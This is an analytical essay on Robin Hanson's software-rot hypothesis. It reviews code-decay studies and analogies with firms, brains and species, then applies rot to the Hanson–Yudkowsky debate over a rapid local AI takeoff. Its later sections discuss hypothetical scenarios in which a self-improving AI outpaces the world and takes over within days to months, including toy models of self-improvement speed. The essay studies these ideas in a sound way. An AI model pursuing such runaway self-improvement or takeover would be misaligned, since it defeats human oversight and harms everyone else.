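# Robin Hanson's software rot argument against rapid AI self-improvement

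## What Hanson means by software rot

People have long disputed whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to outpace the rest of the world. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves its own design and uses the gain to improve itself further. If this happened quickly enough inside one project, the result would be a local takeoff, or "foom", in which that project becomes more capable than the rest of the world combined within days to months. The economist Robin Hanson has doubted this prospect since at least 2008, the year of a debate that Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later collected in a book. Commenting on a takeoff scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Hanson asked on his blog, Overcoming Bias, what could give one small project such a large advantage when everyone else is already innovating as hard as they can.

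Hanson, who spent nine years as a software engineer, uses "software rot" to mean that large programs become harder to change the more people change them. In the end, he told the podcast host Damien Filiatrault in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), "we usually just throw them away". He thinks people who envision a superintelligence that improves itself indefinitely have not accounted for this. He applies the same idea to ems, the subject of his book *The Age of Em*, which are human brains copied into software and run on computers. Ems have no cells to age, but in a post on Overcoming Bias, he recalls guessing that after a few subjective centuries they would be so fragile that copies of fresh scans of young humans would have to replace them.

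### Rot, bit rot and technical debt

In *Why Does Software Rot?*, a 2016 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson hypothesized that systems that have adapted to their contexts "tend to get more fragile and harder to readapt to new contexts". Rot in this sense makes a program harder to change, but a badly rotted program may still run perfectly well, with its file intact. Hanson believes the pattern extends beyond software to firms, brains and most species.

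Programmers also speak of bit rot, which is the failure of unmaintained software because the systems around it have changed. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, gives the example of an old application that stops running after a Windows upgrade. Pluralistic's *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026) points to the year 2038, when 32-bit versions of Unix, which keep time by counting seconds, will reach the largest number they can store, even if nobody has touched the code. Maintenance fixes bit rot, but if Hanson is right, it also causes software rot, because each adaptation makes the next one harder.

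Technical debt is the extra work created later by quick changes made without good design, tests or documentation. Lemire adds that programmers often know about the flaws and leave them because the program works. A team can remove the debt by going back and doing the job properly. Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, the podcast company's write-up of the 2025 interview, distinguishes rot from debt because rot builds up even when programmers write clean code, and they can only manage it or outlive it. That wording is the company's, not a quotation from Hanson.

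Some of Hanson's readers doubt that software rot is distinct from problems that already have names. One commenter on Overcoming Bias said that technical debt is real but that "software rot" refers to nothing. Another suspected Hanson of confusing the wear of a body that is trying to stay the same with a firm's failure to change enough. Someone, evidently Hanson, insisted in an unsigned reply that there is a "third kind" of rot, the fragility that comes from repeated attempts to adapt. To show that this is more than careless work under another name, he needs a mechanism that would cause rot even when programmers are careful.

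### How adaptation uses up modularity

Hanson explains software rot most fully in *Rot*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast he hosts with the philosopher Agnes Callard. He starts with modularity, the division of a system into parts that engineers can change without changing the others. A car maker, for example, can redesign the windshield without changing the brakes or engine. Software engineers aim for the same independence, and a new program usually has much of it.

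According to Hanson, software must then adapt to new programming languages, new hardware, new customer environments and requests for new features. He says each of these usually requires matching changes in several parts at once. Suppose (the example is not his) that an online shop begins to sell abroad. The catalogue must now store a currency with every price, the checkout must convert between currencies, and the invoices must print the currency. These changes work together because all three parts follow one convention, such as writing each price as a currency code and an amount with two decimal places.

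From then on, the parts have to stay matched. When the shop opens in Kuwait, whose dinar divides into a thousand fils, the catalogue needs a third decimal place. A programmer who once could have changed only the catalogue must now also change the checkout, the invoices and anything else that has come to read those prices. Each such change adds dependencies that the original design did not have. The program becomes less modular, a typical change requires edits to more of it, and eventually starting again looks cheaper. Hanson told Callard that Google rewrites basically all its software every three years, though he gave no source for the figure.

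The software engineer Martin Fowler (2026) notes in *Fragments* that programmers are rightly wary of duplicating code that has to stay the same in several places, because duplication makes the code harder to update and inconsistencies more likely. His remark supports the claim that matches are hard to maintain, and it also describes programmers who know this and try to avoid creating them.

Callard questioned the same point, asking why matching changes should make two parts interdependent. Hanson answered that anyone who later changes one part must also change the other to keep them matched. She then asked why programmers don't make the change in a way that needs no match. "I don't think I can give you a good answer", he replied, adding that anyone who writes a lot of software finds it intuitively clear that this happens.

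That admission concerns a step the mechanism depends on. If programmers could always find a change that leaves the parts independent, software could adapt without losing modularity, and it would not rot. The rest of the conversation suggests an answer. Callard recalled an old Apple laptop with a battery she could swap in a café; the later model had a built-in battery and was much smaller. Matching parts closely can improve performance, so designers sometimes choose it knowingly. Hanson also said that a more general structure would often absorb a new demand without piecemeal fixes, but that such structures are hard to find and people typically don't bother to look for them. On this reading, a change that keeps the parts independent often exists, but programmers choose a patch because it takes less work at the time. Rot would then result from the effort good design takes, and would vary with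 that effort.

Two decades earlier, the computer scientist David Parnas offered a different mechanism, which he called "ignorant surgery". In a passage quoted on the site of Eclipse, the open-source software project, he blames people who change a program without knowing its design. Their changes break the original concept, so anyone who wants to understand the program must learn both the old rules and the exceptions. Eventually nobody understands it, including the original designers, and changes take longer and introduce more bugs. Hanson describes the same symptoms, but the two accounts differ on the remedy. Good documentation and a stable team should prevent most of the damage if ignorance causes it. But if dependencies are the cause, even a team with perfect knowledge of the program would find that each change affects more of it than the last. Programmers' common experience, which Hanson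 cites, can't show which mechanism is at work, because most large programs have suffered from both.

### Architecture and content

The 2016 post was a reply to Lemire, who had objected, among other things, that Hanson offered no mechanism. In it, Hanson described rot differently, in terms of content and architecture. Content is the part of a system that is easy to add to or change without changing the rest. Architecture is everything else, though he allows that there is no sharp line between the two. In the online shop, a new product in the catalogue is content, and the convention for writing prices is architecture. Hanson claims that the architecture becomes harder to change as it grows and as people fit more content to it.

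Hanson's substantive claim is that more of a system becomes architecture over time. That architecture is hard to change is true by his definition. His conversation with Callard suggests that the trend might arise because each new match ties something programmers could once change by itself to other parts, which turns content into architecture.

The distinction also lets Hanson explain why some systems grow old and large without collapsing. When an architecture suits a stable problem, people can add content to it for decades, and a rival would have to rebuild too much to compete. If a new environment then requires a different architecture, a large system is hard to change, and its owners mostly have to start over.

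A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias points out a distinction missing from this account. An architecture may lose flexibility because people compromised it to support particular content, or it may never have had the flexibility that a changed world now demands. The reader's example of the second case is the programming language C, which is clumsy for generic code (code written once to work on many types of data) because its designers did not build it for that purpose, not because of hasty additions. Only the gradual loss of flexibility is rot in the sense of the 2016 hypothesis. An architecture that was unsuitable from the start would need a rewrite even if no later change had side effects, so a discarded program is not by itself evidence of rot.

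### Refactoring and abstraction

The standard remedy for tangled code is refactoring, which means reorganising the code without changing what it does, so that later changes are easier. In the shop's software, a programmer might move everything to do with prices into one component that the catalogue, checkout and invoices all use. Adding another currency would then require a change in only one place.

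Hanson grants that refactoring works for a while. When Callard asked why programmers cannot simply refactor again, he answered that they can, but that it is "not as effective", without explaining why. Hanson (2016) made a similar point on a mailing list, in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, to a correspondent who expected that people could clear the accumulated clutter out of an em's mind. He wrote that programmers try to make legacy systems young again by refactoring, but that this is very hard and has "only limited success". He is more careful in his Overcoming Bias post about decay, where he admits that some designers report having completely halted the aging of their systems. He attributes most of these cases to small and simple systems, stable environments or "crazy amounts of redesign effort". So his considered view seems to be that nobody knows how to prevent rot with a reasonable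 amount of effort, which is weaker than saying that nobody can prevent it.

Parnas (1994), a software engineer, took a similar view in *Software aging*. He wrote that engineers cannot prevent aging but can limit its effects, temporarily reverse some of the damage and prepare for when a program is no longer viable.

Abstraction is the more ambitious remedy. A programmer looks for a structure general enough to cover new cases before they arrive. Hanson's best example is the software library for matrices, the rectangular arrays of numbers used throughout science. Mathematicians settled long ago what a matrix is and how to multiply two of them, and they don't want to revise those definitions, so a programmer can leave such code alone for decades and find that it still works. But the library lasts largely because nobody needs to adapt it, and the hypothesis doesn't cover programs that never have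 to adapt, so the example shows less about abstraction than it first appears to.

According to Scalable Path, Hanson is sceptical of total rewrites because the live system keeps changing while the new one lags behind. His hosts countered with the "strangler" pattern, in which programmers replace a system module by module until nothing old remains. He conceded that this works but held that it only delays the inevitable. But once programmers have replaced every module, they have already replaced the whole system.

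### A toy model of rot and replacement

A simple model, which is not Hanson's and uses arbitrary numbers, illustrates how rot would affect a system whose owners can rebuild it whenever they like. The first change to a program takes 1.18 units of effort, and each later change takes 0.09 more than the one before, to represent lost modularity. Change number k, counting from zero, therefore takes 1.18 + 0.09k units. A rebuild takes R units and resets k to zero.

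If the owners rebuild after every n changes, they pay R once per cycle plus the rising cost of the changes. The average cost per change is

R/n + 1.18 + 0.09(n − 1)/2.

Waiting longer spreads the rebuild over more changes, which lowers the first term, but it also means more time working on a rotted program, which raises the last term. The total is lowest near n = √(2R/0.09).

| Changes between rebuilds | Average cost, R = 60 | Average cost, R = 6 |
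|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.36 | 2.56 |
| 12 | 6.68 | 2.18 |
| 37 | 4.42 | 2.96 |
| 100 | 6.24 | 5.70 |

With R = 60, the owners do best to rebuild after about 37 changes, at an average cost of 4.42 per change. With R = 6, they should rebuild after about 12, at an average of 2.18. If they never rebuilt, the cost of each change would rise without limit, reaching 10.18 by the 101st. Under a sensible policy, rot adds a steady surcharge to the basic cost of 1.18, and the owners replace the software periodically while continuing to change it.

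The surcharge depends heavily on the rebuild cost, R, and there are signs that R has fallen. According to *Disposable software* (Seth's Blog, 2026), now that AI coding tools are widespread, new software is often easier to write than old software is to maintain. In the model, cutting R to a tenth lowers the surcharge from 3.24 to about 1.00, and owners benefit from replacing their programs three times as often.

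The model's assumption that R is fixed favors the owners. Real programs gain features over time, and a rebuild has to reproduce the ones people still use. If R kept growing with the system, the best interval between rebuilds would lengthen and the average cost would keep rising, so improvement would slow down without stopping.

Suppose the programmers refactor after every ten changes, and each refactoring halves k. Then k settles into a cycle between 10 and 20, and no change takes more than 2.89 units of work. If R = 60 and each refactoring takes less than about 19 units, this beats rebuilding, and the program never needs replacing. Hanson's conclusion that refactoring only postpones the end therefore depends on repeated refactoring either becoming less effective, as he remarked to Callard, or taking more work each time.

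## How far the pattern holds in software, firms, brains and species

In a 2016 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson recalled his 2012 list of systems that rot, which included software, human and animal brains, product design, species and individual cells. He told Callard that software is the case people understand best. Researchers have also counted changes to software and estimated how much work they took.

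### Measurements of code decay

The idea predates Hanson. In *A model of large program development*, Belady and Lehman (1976) proposed a law of increasing entropy, under which a program grows more disordered unless people do specific work to prevent it. A companion law, which *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (2013) dates to 1974, holds that people keep changing a program they use until it becomes cheaper to replace it. Lehman later restated the entropy law in terms of complexity and added that greater complexity makes a program harder to change.

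Under Lehman's law, a program grows more complex unless people work to prevent it. The program can therefore last as long as someone keeps doing that work, whereas Hanson expects the work to lose its effect. The exception also makes the law hard to refute, because anyone who finds a program getting simpler can assume that its programmers did the necessary work.

Eick, Graves and colleagues (2001), in *Does Code Decay?*, looked for the effect in the records of a large telephone switch. They called code decayed if it was harder to change than it should be. They studied one subsystem of about 2,500 files, which some 500 programmers had edited about 130,000 times. The chance that a work order touched more than one file rose from a low of under 2 percent in 1989 to over 5 percent in 1996. A work order usually covered only part of a larger change, so the rise is more informative than the low percentages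 themselves.

Eick and colleagues also mapped which modules programmers tended to change together. At the end of 1988 the modules formed two clusters, and the distance between the clusters was 6.4 times their typical spread. A year later the ratio was 3.8, and by 1996 it was 3.6. This is the loss of modularity that Hanson describes, although most of it happened in a single year rather than gradually. They suggest that unanticipated new features helped cause it, but caution that some of the trend may be due to the subsystem's growth. They found no dramatic, widespread decay, and programmers could still add features to the switch after fifteen years.

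A wider change matters only if it takes more work. Graves and Mockus (1998), in *Inferring Change Effort from Configuration Management Databases*, estimated the work for 2,794 changes that eleven developers made to the 5ESS telephone switch over 45 months. Time sheets gave each developer's total effort per month but not the effort per change, so Graves and Mockus divided each month's total among the changes then open. They fitted a model that predicted effort from a change's size, purpose, date and developer, then used the predictions to correct the division, repeating both steps until the estimates settled. A change begun a year later took about 20 percent more effort than a similar earlier one, with a margin of error from 5 to 39 percent. At the central rate, the effort needed for a change doubles in just under four years.

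All eleven developers had at least seven years' experience when the period began, so their own ignorance of the program probably doesn't explain the rise. That counts somewhat against Parnas's "ignorant surgery", although less careful colleagues could have done the damage. Customers' requests may also have been getting harder in ways the model didn't account for. Both studies come from the same switch project, so they are not independent confirmations.

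Evidence from open-source software is more mixed. Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011), in *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, tested Lehman's laws on 705 releases of nine programs. All nine kept changing and growing, but whether they became more complex depended on the measure. The number of connections between modules through shared variables rose in every program, though it fell as a share of possible connections in eight of the nine.

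In *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, Israeli and Feitelson followed the core of the Linux operating system through 810 versions released between 1994 and 2008. They measured the complexity of each function, a named unit of code, by counting the points where it can branch. The share of functions scoring above 10, a common warning level, fell from 15 percent to about 8 percent, mainly because programmers added many small, simple functions. Meanwhile, the number of functions scoring 50 or more grew from 15 to about 400.

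One of the worst functions reached a score of almost 600. Programmers then replaced its long chain of cases with a table, and the score dropped to 6. So refactoring can undo years of accumulated complexity in one place. But branch counts don't measure how long a change takes, so neither of these open-source studies tests rot as directly as Graves and Mockus did.

### How often Google rewrites its software

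Hanson exaggerates when he says that Google rewrites basically all its software every three years, but there is some truth in the remark. Henderson, who had worked at Google for more than ten years, writes in *Software Engineering at Google* that most of the company's software "gets rewritten every few years" and that this consumes a large fraction of its resources. Google's own book on engineering, though, describes practices for software the company expects to last for decades. Derek Jones, on the blog The Shape of Code, estimates that half of Google's services disappear within about 4.1 years, compared with about seven for mainframe software, but his figure counts products the company withdraws rather than code it rewrites.

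Henderson says Google rewrites its software because requirements change within a few years, newer technology becomes available, and engineers take better care of code they feel is theirs. He also mentions accumulated complexity, which is the only reason that resembles rot, and much of it served requirements that no longer matter. Google's rewrites therefore support Hanson's claim that large companies often start over, but only partly support his explanation.

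### Lemire's counterexamples

In his 2015 criticism, Lemire says that software which people develop aggressively for years tends to be more robust. His examples are programs that people have changed heavily for decades, which he says has made them more flexible. Linus Torvalds wrote the Linux kernel for personal computers with Intel's 386 processor, and it now runs on phones and much of the internet. The name of the Apache web server is a pun on "a patched server". Lemire programs in Java with a library that dates to 1998 or earlier.

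He credits modularity, along with testing and other tools. The kernel had more than 20 million lines of code when he wrote, far more than any programmer can remember. But if a phone has no sound, a programmer can narrow the search to the sound driver, which may have only a few thousand lines.

Lemire also argues that if old software grew inflexible, every start-up would have to rewrite Apache or the MySQL database for its own needs. This is less persuasive, because a start-up usually runs MySQL as it is and builds around it. The database has to be useful for that, but it doesn't have to be easy to change.

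The word "flexible" causes similar trouble in the discussion below his post. A reader called Alex agreed that Linux runs on far more machines than it once did, but thought it had become harder to modify. Early on, Alex said, a programmer could just change an interface, the agreed way for parts of the kernel to communicate. Now the same change affects hundreds of device drivers and thousands of programmers who expect the old interface. Lemire replied that his relatively inexperienced students had written new Linux modules, and that staying compatible with old software is a choice. The two were partly talking about different tasks. Only Alex's example bears on whether the architecture has stiffened, because changing an interface changes the architecture in Hanson's sense, while adding a module changes content.

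Another commenter, Andre Vellino, said that "Hanson's law", as Lemire had called it, was true of the telephone switches made by the Canadian company Nortel. As the software grew, it became more brittle, until almost everything depended on everything else. Nortel did a lot of refactoring, which one director compared to changing the wheels of a moving truck. Vellino also described programmers who built a new feature by copying a colleague's code and altering the parts they understood. That is poor practice, and he thought the law held only for software without good modularity. Nortel's software clearly decayed, but this is weak evidence that careful programmers would have the same problem.

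### Whether Hanson's reply can be tested

Hanson replied to Lemire that systems like Linux seem to grow old and large because their core architecture doesn't change. Some evidence supports this. Israeli and Feitelson note that code for particular processors and devices makes up a major part of Linux but is practically external to its core. Linux could therefore have added support for most of the new machines that impressed Lemire without changing its core architecture. Neamtiu and colleagues found that programmers changed interfaces about a tenth as often as they changed the code behind them.

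The reply also risks protecting the hypothesis from any counterexample. If a heavily changed program survives, Hanson can say that its core architecture stayed the same, and if its owners replace it, he can say that it rotted. His definition makes this easy because it counts whatever proves changeable as content.

To avoid circular reasoning, researchers would have to define a program's architecture before seeing how the program fares. In Linux, for example, they could list the core interfaces in an early version and then estimate how much effort later changes to them took, as Graves and Mockus did for changes to the telephone switch. Hanson's hypothesis predicts that similar changes would take more effort as the kernel grew. Lemire asked for a similar test, writing that if Hanson were right, people should be able to measure "software age" and find that Linux ages faster than programs nobody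 touches.

Even a rising cost would not show how the inflexibility arose. Lemire and Hanson agree that some companies are replacing the Oracle database, which Hanson attributed to an architecture that did not match their needs well enough. The Overcoming Bias reader who gave the example of C objected that Oracle, too, was never flexible enough. Lemire's account fits this objection, because Oracle's designers did not build it to run on thousands of servers.

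In practice it can be hard to tell an unsuitable design from one that has lost its flexibility. Eick and colleagues studied a telephone switch whose designers had assumed that every phone stays in one place. Mobile phones broke that assumption, so the design was inadequate from the start, but Eick and colleagues add that changes which violate a design also make later changes harder. If the world changes enough, it will expose the limits of any architecture, and the patches that follow can cause rot.

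### Firms

Hanson told Callard that firms rot in the sense that they grow faster when young and slower when old. A small firm needs few rules. As it grows, it invents its own procedures, and each department comes to assume that the others will keep working as they do. When one department proposes a change, the others resist. In the 2025 interview *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, he added that half the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, were not in it twenty years earlier.

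Each fact is weak evidence by itself. A firm can grow more slowly because it has reached most of its customers, and it can drop out of the index because another firm bought it. The hypothesis requires that a firm which has adapted to one setting has more trouble adapting to another.

*The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia* tests something much closer to this, with data from the history of the US computer industry. In "Red Queen" competition, each firm has to keep improving because its rivals do. The researchers argue that firms that survive such competition become well suited to their market, which makes moving into a new one more dangerous for them. Their managers are also especially likely to attempt such a move, because past success leads them to overestimate the firm's ability to change. The researchers modeled this argument, estimated the model with the industry data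 and found support for both parts.

The first part matches Hanson's hypothesis almost exactly. The second fits badly with his picture of old firms whose departments block change, since these survivors are unusually eager to change and get into trouble when they do. The study also concerns a firm's fit with its market, and a firm could fit an old market too closely without any tangle of internal procedures, so the study supports the pattern better than it supports Hanson's mechanism.

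Hanson thinks some social systems rot faster than others. He told Callard that legal systems plausibly rot but languages do not seem to, perhaps because languages have few parts that must match. He also suggested that government agencies may rot without disappearing because they face little competition. If so, whether an organization survives is not a reliable sign of whether it has rotted.

### Brains and ems

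Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to learn new material and handle unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, which draws on knowledge a person already has. Fluid intelligence declines with age, while crystallized intelligence holds up much better. Hanson sees this pattern as rot, and suggested to Callard that the brain probably becomes inflexible because learning creates more and more interconnections, much as changes do in a program.

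The obvious rival explanation for mental decline is that brain cells age. One reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that neurons die and plaques build up, and that muscle and liver cells also decline although their tasks never change. The reader argued that it would be odd for the brain alone to decline for a completely different reason. Someone who appears to be Hanson replied only that it is "far from obvious" that cell aging causes all of the decline, and that if learning systems rot as designed systems do, minds should too.

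Another commenter looked for a case that biology could not explain and cited physicist Max Planck's remark that outdated scientific theories disappear only when their supporters die. A loss of about five IQ points per decade seemed too small to explain such stubbornness. But scientists who have spent a career on a theory also have good reason to defend it. Lemire makes a similar point about ordinary workers, who gain less from a new skill once they can make a living with their old ones. Incentives could therefore make older people less adaptable even if their brains were as flexible as ever.

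Experience and cell aging increase together over a human life, so the decline of fluid intelligence could be due to either. A better test would compare people of the same age and health who have had to readapt to very different degrees. On Hanson's account, those who had adapted most should find the next change hardest, but practice at adapting could just as easily help.

Ems would settle the matter, since they have no cells to age, but nobody has made one. Hanson's estimates of their useful life vary. The chapter summary on the website for his book *The Age of Em* (2016) gives a few subjective centuries, the same as his blog post, and says ems must then retire because they can no longer compete with younger ones. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he put their useful career at "perhaps a subjective century", and on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show he again said roughly a century.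 Retired ems would run at a slower speed rather than be deleted.

The figures are loose enough to be compatible, and their basis matters more than the difference between them. According to the chapter summary, brains become inflexible as other complex adaptive systems do. The forecast applies this hypothesis to ems with minds older than any human brain has ever been, so it cannot also be evidence for the hypothesis.

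Hanson also expects brains to rot more slowly than ordinary software. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he describes the brain as a marvel of integration and abstraction. Artificial software relies more on modularity, which makes it smaller and quicker to build but also makes it rot faster. This seems to conflict with what he told Callard, that software whose parts depended on one another from the beginning would rot faster than modular software. The two statements are consistent if abstraction slows rot, because a sufficiently general structure can absorb new demands without a patch. In that case, loss of modularity is only one cause of rot, and counting the dependencies in a system would not be enough to predict how quickly it will rot.

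### Generalist species

Hanson told Callard about a beetle that lives in a varied, changing environment. If some of its descendants settle in a desert, they become better at desert life but would struggle in a jungle where the original beetle could have coped. Specialized species like these go extinct more easily and leave fewer descendant species.

In his post on decay on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls some generalist species a clear exception to his rule. If every species rotted, he argues, life would have become steadily worse at adapting to new conditions and would eventually have died out. It could have survived if a few places on Earth had hardly changed, because species there would not have needed to adapt. All later life would then descend from those species, and the longer ago a species' ancestors had left such a refuge, the sooner it would die out. Hanson says that we do not see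 this. Generalist species have adapted many times over the eons and can still adapt, although their individual organisms grow old.

This is a large concession, because it means a complex system can keep adapting for an extremely long time without rotting. Hanson keeps the rest of his view by considering how many resources this takes. Evolution might have found a design principle, unknown to humans, that prevents rot with few resources, but he asks why it then didn't also use the principle to make individual bodies that never age. He thinks it more likely that no such method exists and that evolution "has just continually paid a large cost". Species that avoided it may have won for a while before they rotted and died out.

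He does not say what staying adaptable would require, so his guess is difficult to check. His argument from aging bodies also has a gap. As he told Callard, most animals die from predators and other causes before old age can kill them. Natural selection therefore only weakly favors a body that could last indefinitely, even if building one took few resources. Organisms would age even if evolution had an easy way to keep species adaptable, so their aging is little evidence of how hard that is.

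## From software rot to doubts about a rapid local takeoff

Hanson argued against a rapid local takeoff for years before he connected the subject to software rot. In late 2008 he debated it with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, and in 2011 they debated it again in person at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges.

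Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking, and Hanson thought economic growth might then become much faster. They disagreed about whether one project would get far ahead of everybody else. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to do so within weeks or even hours. Hanson considered this possible but unlikely, for reasons that had little to do with systems aging.

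### What Hanson and Yudkowsky argued

In his post "I Heart Cyc" of 1 December 2008, Hanson defended a lesson that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had drawn from Eurisko, a program Lenat wrote in the 1980s. Eurisko could modify its own rules of thumb, and it improved for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and went on to build Cyc, a vast store of common-sense knowledge that people entered by hand. He thought AI researchers overrated architecture, meaning the overall design of a mind, and neglected content, the many particular things it knows. Hanson found this plausible and added that, if true, it would make takeoffs driven by a new architecture less plausible.

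Yudkowsky set out his case the same day in "Recursive Self-Improvement". He argued that human brains have so far improved technology while staying much the same, and progress has still been roughly exponential. An AI that redesigns itself adds a feedback loop. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If an investor spends the interest, the total earned grows linearly, y = mt. If the investor buys more bonds with it, the total grows at a rate proportional to its size, dy/dt = my, which makes the growth exponential.

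Yudkowsky used such equations to argue that a process which improves its own improver should either run out of improvements quickly or explode, though he did not think anyone could predict an AI's progress by solving them. Steady improvement would require "exactly the right law of diminishing returns". His first example of a process that runs out was a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a machine. It can optimize itself once, run perhaps 50 percent faster, and never improve again. His second was Eurisko, which he thought stalled because it was far too weak to keep finding improvements.

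In "Hard Takeoff", posted a day later, Yudkowsky briefly considered a possibility close to rot, that "increasing complexity will defeat the ability of the designer to make changes". He dismissed this as a fairy tale, arguing that natural selection is a very poor designer but kept improving the brains of human ancestors for millions of years without visibly slowing down.

That evidence is weaker against Hanson's later hypothesis than it looks. Hanson came to accept that some generalist species adapt indefinitely, and guessed that keeping them adaptable requires large sacrifices, so a line of species that kept improving fits his view. Yudkowsky also believed that a tangled design is hard to improve, at least in people. In another post that week, he called the human brain "spaghetti code" that nobody had designed for upgrades, which was one reason he expected humans to fall behind. He assumed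 that an AI's design would be easier to work on.

Hanson came closest to the software rot argument in "Is the City-ularity Near?", a 2010 post. He wrote that nobody fully understands why New York works so well, and that much of its layout suits old technology such as horses and typewriters. He thought a city works well mainly because people have got a great many details right, though someone might still dream of finding a grand theory of cities, using it to build a perfect new city, and dominating the world. He argued that minds also consist of parts that depend intricately on one another, and that nobody knows enough to manage a vast redesign, so minds "best improve gradually".

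Interdependent parts are also central to Hanson's account of rot, but in 2010 he used them to argue that sweeping changes are difficult because a designer cannot foresee their effects. He did not claim then that a mind becomes harder to change as it adapts.

Neither rot nor legacy code comes up in the Jane Street debate or in the summaries Hanson wrote in 2011 and 2013. The idea of starting over appears mainly in another comparison with cities, in which Hanson imagined planners clearing a spot in the desert and inviting the world to a better-designed New York. He predicted that few people would come, so in 2011 he expected the fresh start to lose to the old system.

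His summaries relied on the history of innovation instead. Most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and these leak from one team to another. He wrote that there have been only three large and lasting increases in growth in the last few million years, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and that the gains were more widely shared each time.

### Fifteen reasons that do not mention rot

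Hanson returned to the subject in *The Age of Em*. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson describes a scenario in which a small team finds a powerful new architecture for its AI. The AI then becomes better than the rest of the world combined at innovating or stealing resources, and takes over within days to months. Hanson compares this to a comic book plot and gives fifteen reasons to think it unlikely.

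Three of Hanson's reasons for doubting a rapid local takeoff concern the record of AI research. High-level architecture has made only a modest difference in sixty years, proposals for new architectures are increasingly rare, and progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware.

Eight concern minds:

- Brains are very complex systems in which a mass of capable detail matters more than architecture.
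- Human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates.
- The difference at first let humans innovate faster without directly making them perform better.
- Humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, which probably pays off only past a threshold and so needs no great difference in brains.
- Humans are bad at most mental tasks that did not matter to their ancestors.
- Many human biases are useful adaptations to a complicated social life.
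- Many separate parts of the brain contribute to each task, which would explain why people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others.
- Even a very smart AI would probably have many biases.

The last four are about research. Society may underfund it, but not vastly; most economic progress does not come from basic research; most research progress does not come from a few geniuses; and intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work.

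Of Hanson's reasons, the one about complex systems is closest to software rot, but he doesn't say there that such systems become harder to change as they age. A reader of Muehlhauser's blog complained that the works Hanson cites often support his claims less strongly than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

Most of the fifteen reasons cast doubt on whether one AI would find a decisive set of improvements before anyone else. Rot, by contrast, would make it harder and harder for an AI to add improvements to itself, even if it kept finding them.

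### The argument, premise by premise

Hanson connects software rot to AI self-improvement in "More Than Death, Fear Decay", a post on Overcoming Bias that he wrote after *The Age of Em* came out in 2016. He writes that some people imagine a simple and general learning algorithm will soon make possible an eternal superintelligence that can improve itself indefinitely and preserve its values. He expects that these visions "have not sufficiently considered system rot, among other issues", but doesn't develop the point. Lemire, a critic of the argument, had already made the connection explicit in 2015, when his own wording of "Hanson's law" covered any software system, "including advanced intelligences".

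A full argument from rot against a local takeoff would run roughly as follows.

1. Complex systems rot as they adapt.
2. A self-improving AI is a complex system that keeps adapting.
3. Nobody can prevent rot at a reasonable cost.
4. The AI therefore gains less and less from each unit of work on itself, until a fresh system can beat it.
5. The fresh system comes from outside the project, or comes too slowly for the project to keep its lead.

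Hanson states the first and third premises in the post, and he implies the second by applying rot to superintelligence. He made the fourth claim about software and firms on Minds Almost Meeting, but not about AI. The fifth premise does not appear in anything he wrote about rot, and without it the other four imply only that individual AIs wear out.

The second premise involves a choice of comparison. In 2012 Yudkowsky complained about people who argue that one thing must behave like another because the two are similar, when anyone can pick a different similarity. Hanson replied in 2013 that he preferred categories that researchers had already found useful on related problems. Software rot meets that standard fairly well, since engineers have studied software aging for half a century.

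But human programmers maintained the software in those studies. Yudkowsky pointed out at Jane Street that an AI could read and rewrite every part of itself and run controlled experiments on its own thinking. If Parnas was right that rot comes from people changing programs they don't understand, these abilities would prevent much of it. They would help less if each adaptation creates dependencies that even a perfectly informed programmer has to respect.

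Changes that take more and more work are not enough to support the fourth premise, because the AI also becomes more able to do that work. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI's first change to itself takes a day and that each change makes it work 10 percent faster. After 100 changes, it works almost 14,000 times as fast as at the start. How long these changes take depends on how much work rot adds.

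| Extra work for each successive change | Time for 100 changes |
|---|---|
| None | 11 days |
| 8 percent of the first change's work, added each time | 20 days |
| 5 percent more than the change before | 22 days |
| 10 percent more than the change before | 100 days |
| 12 percent more than the change before | 278 days |
| 15 percent more than the change before | about 5 years |
| 20 percent more than the change before | about 180 years |

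If rot adds a fixed amount of work with each change, as in the earlier toy model of rot and replacement, it hardly delays the takeoff, because the AI's speed compounds. If rot compounds too, the outcome depends on which grows faster. If rot increases the work by 10 percent per change, it cancels the AI's gain in speed, and every change takes a day. At 12 percent, each change takes slightly longer than the last, but the AI continues to improve. This is a middle course between an explosion and a halt, and it doesn't require the exact balance that Yudkowsky thought such a course would need.

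Nobody knows which row would apply to a real AI. Scalable Path's summary of its interview with Hanson describes future changes as "exponentially harder" but gives no rate. Graves and Mockus estimated a yearly rise of 20 percent, spread over hundreds of changes. The rise per change was therefore tiny, but those changes also didn't make the developers any faster. The relevant quantity is the extra work that comes with each gain in ability, which Graves and Mockus had no reason to measure.

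### An AI that builds its own successor

The table also assumes that the AI never starts over. If it can design a clean successor and hand over its work, the project can keep its lead even though each AI in it eventually rots. Hanson's own example of Google fits this pattern, since it has remained the same company through all its software rewrites.

A reader of Overcoming Bias suggested something similar for AI. An AI could edit its "children", or two AIs could combine their core algorithms in a new one, and selection would remove the offspring that had lost their flexibility. Another reader objected that Hanson's argument depends heavily on where one system ends and the next begins. Modern Linux still includes code from early Unix, and competitors buy pieces of bankrupt companies. Hanson defines a takeoff in terms of a project, so it matters little whether the project contains one lasting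 mind or a hundred short-lived ones.

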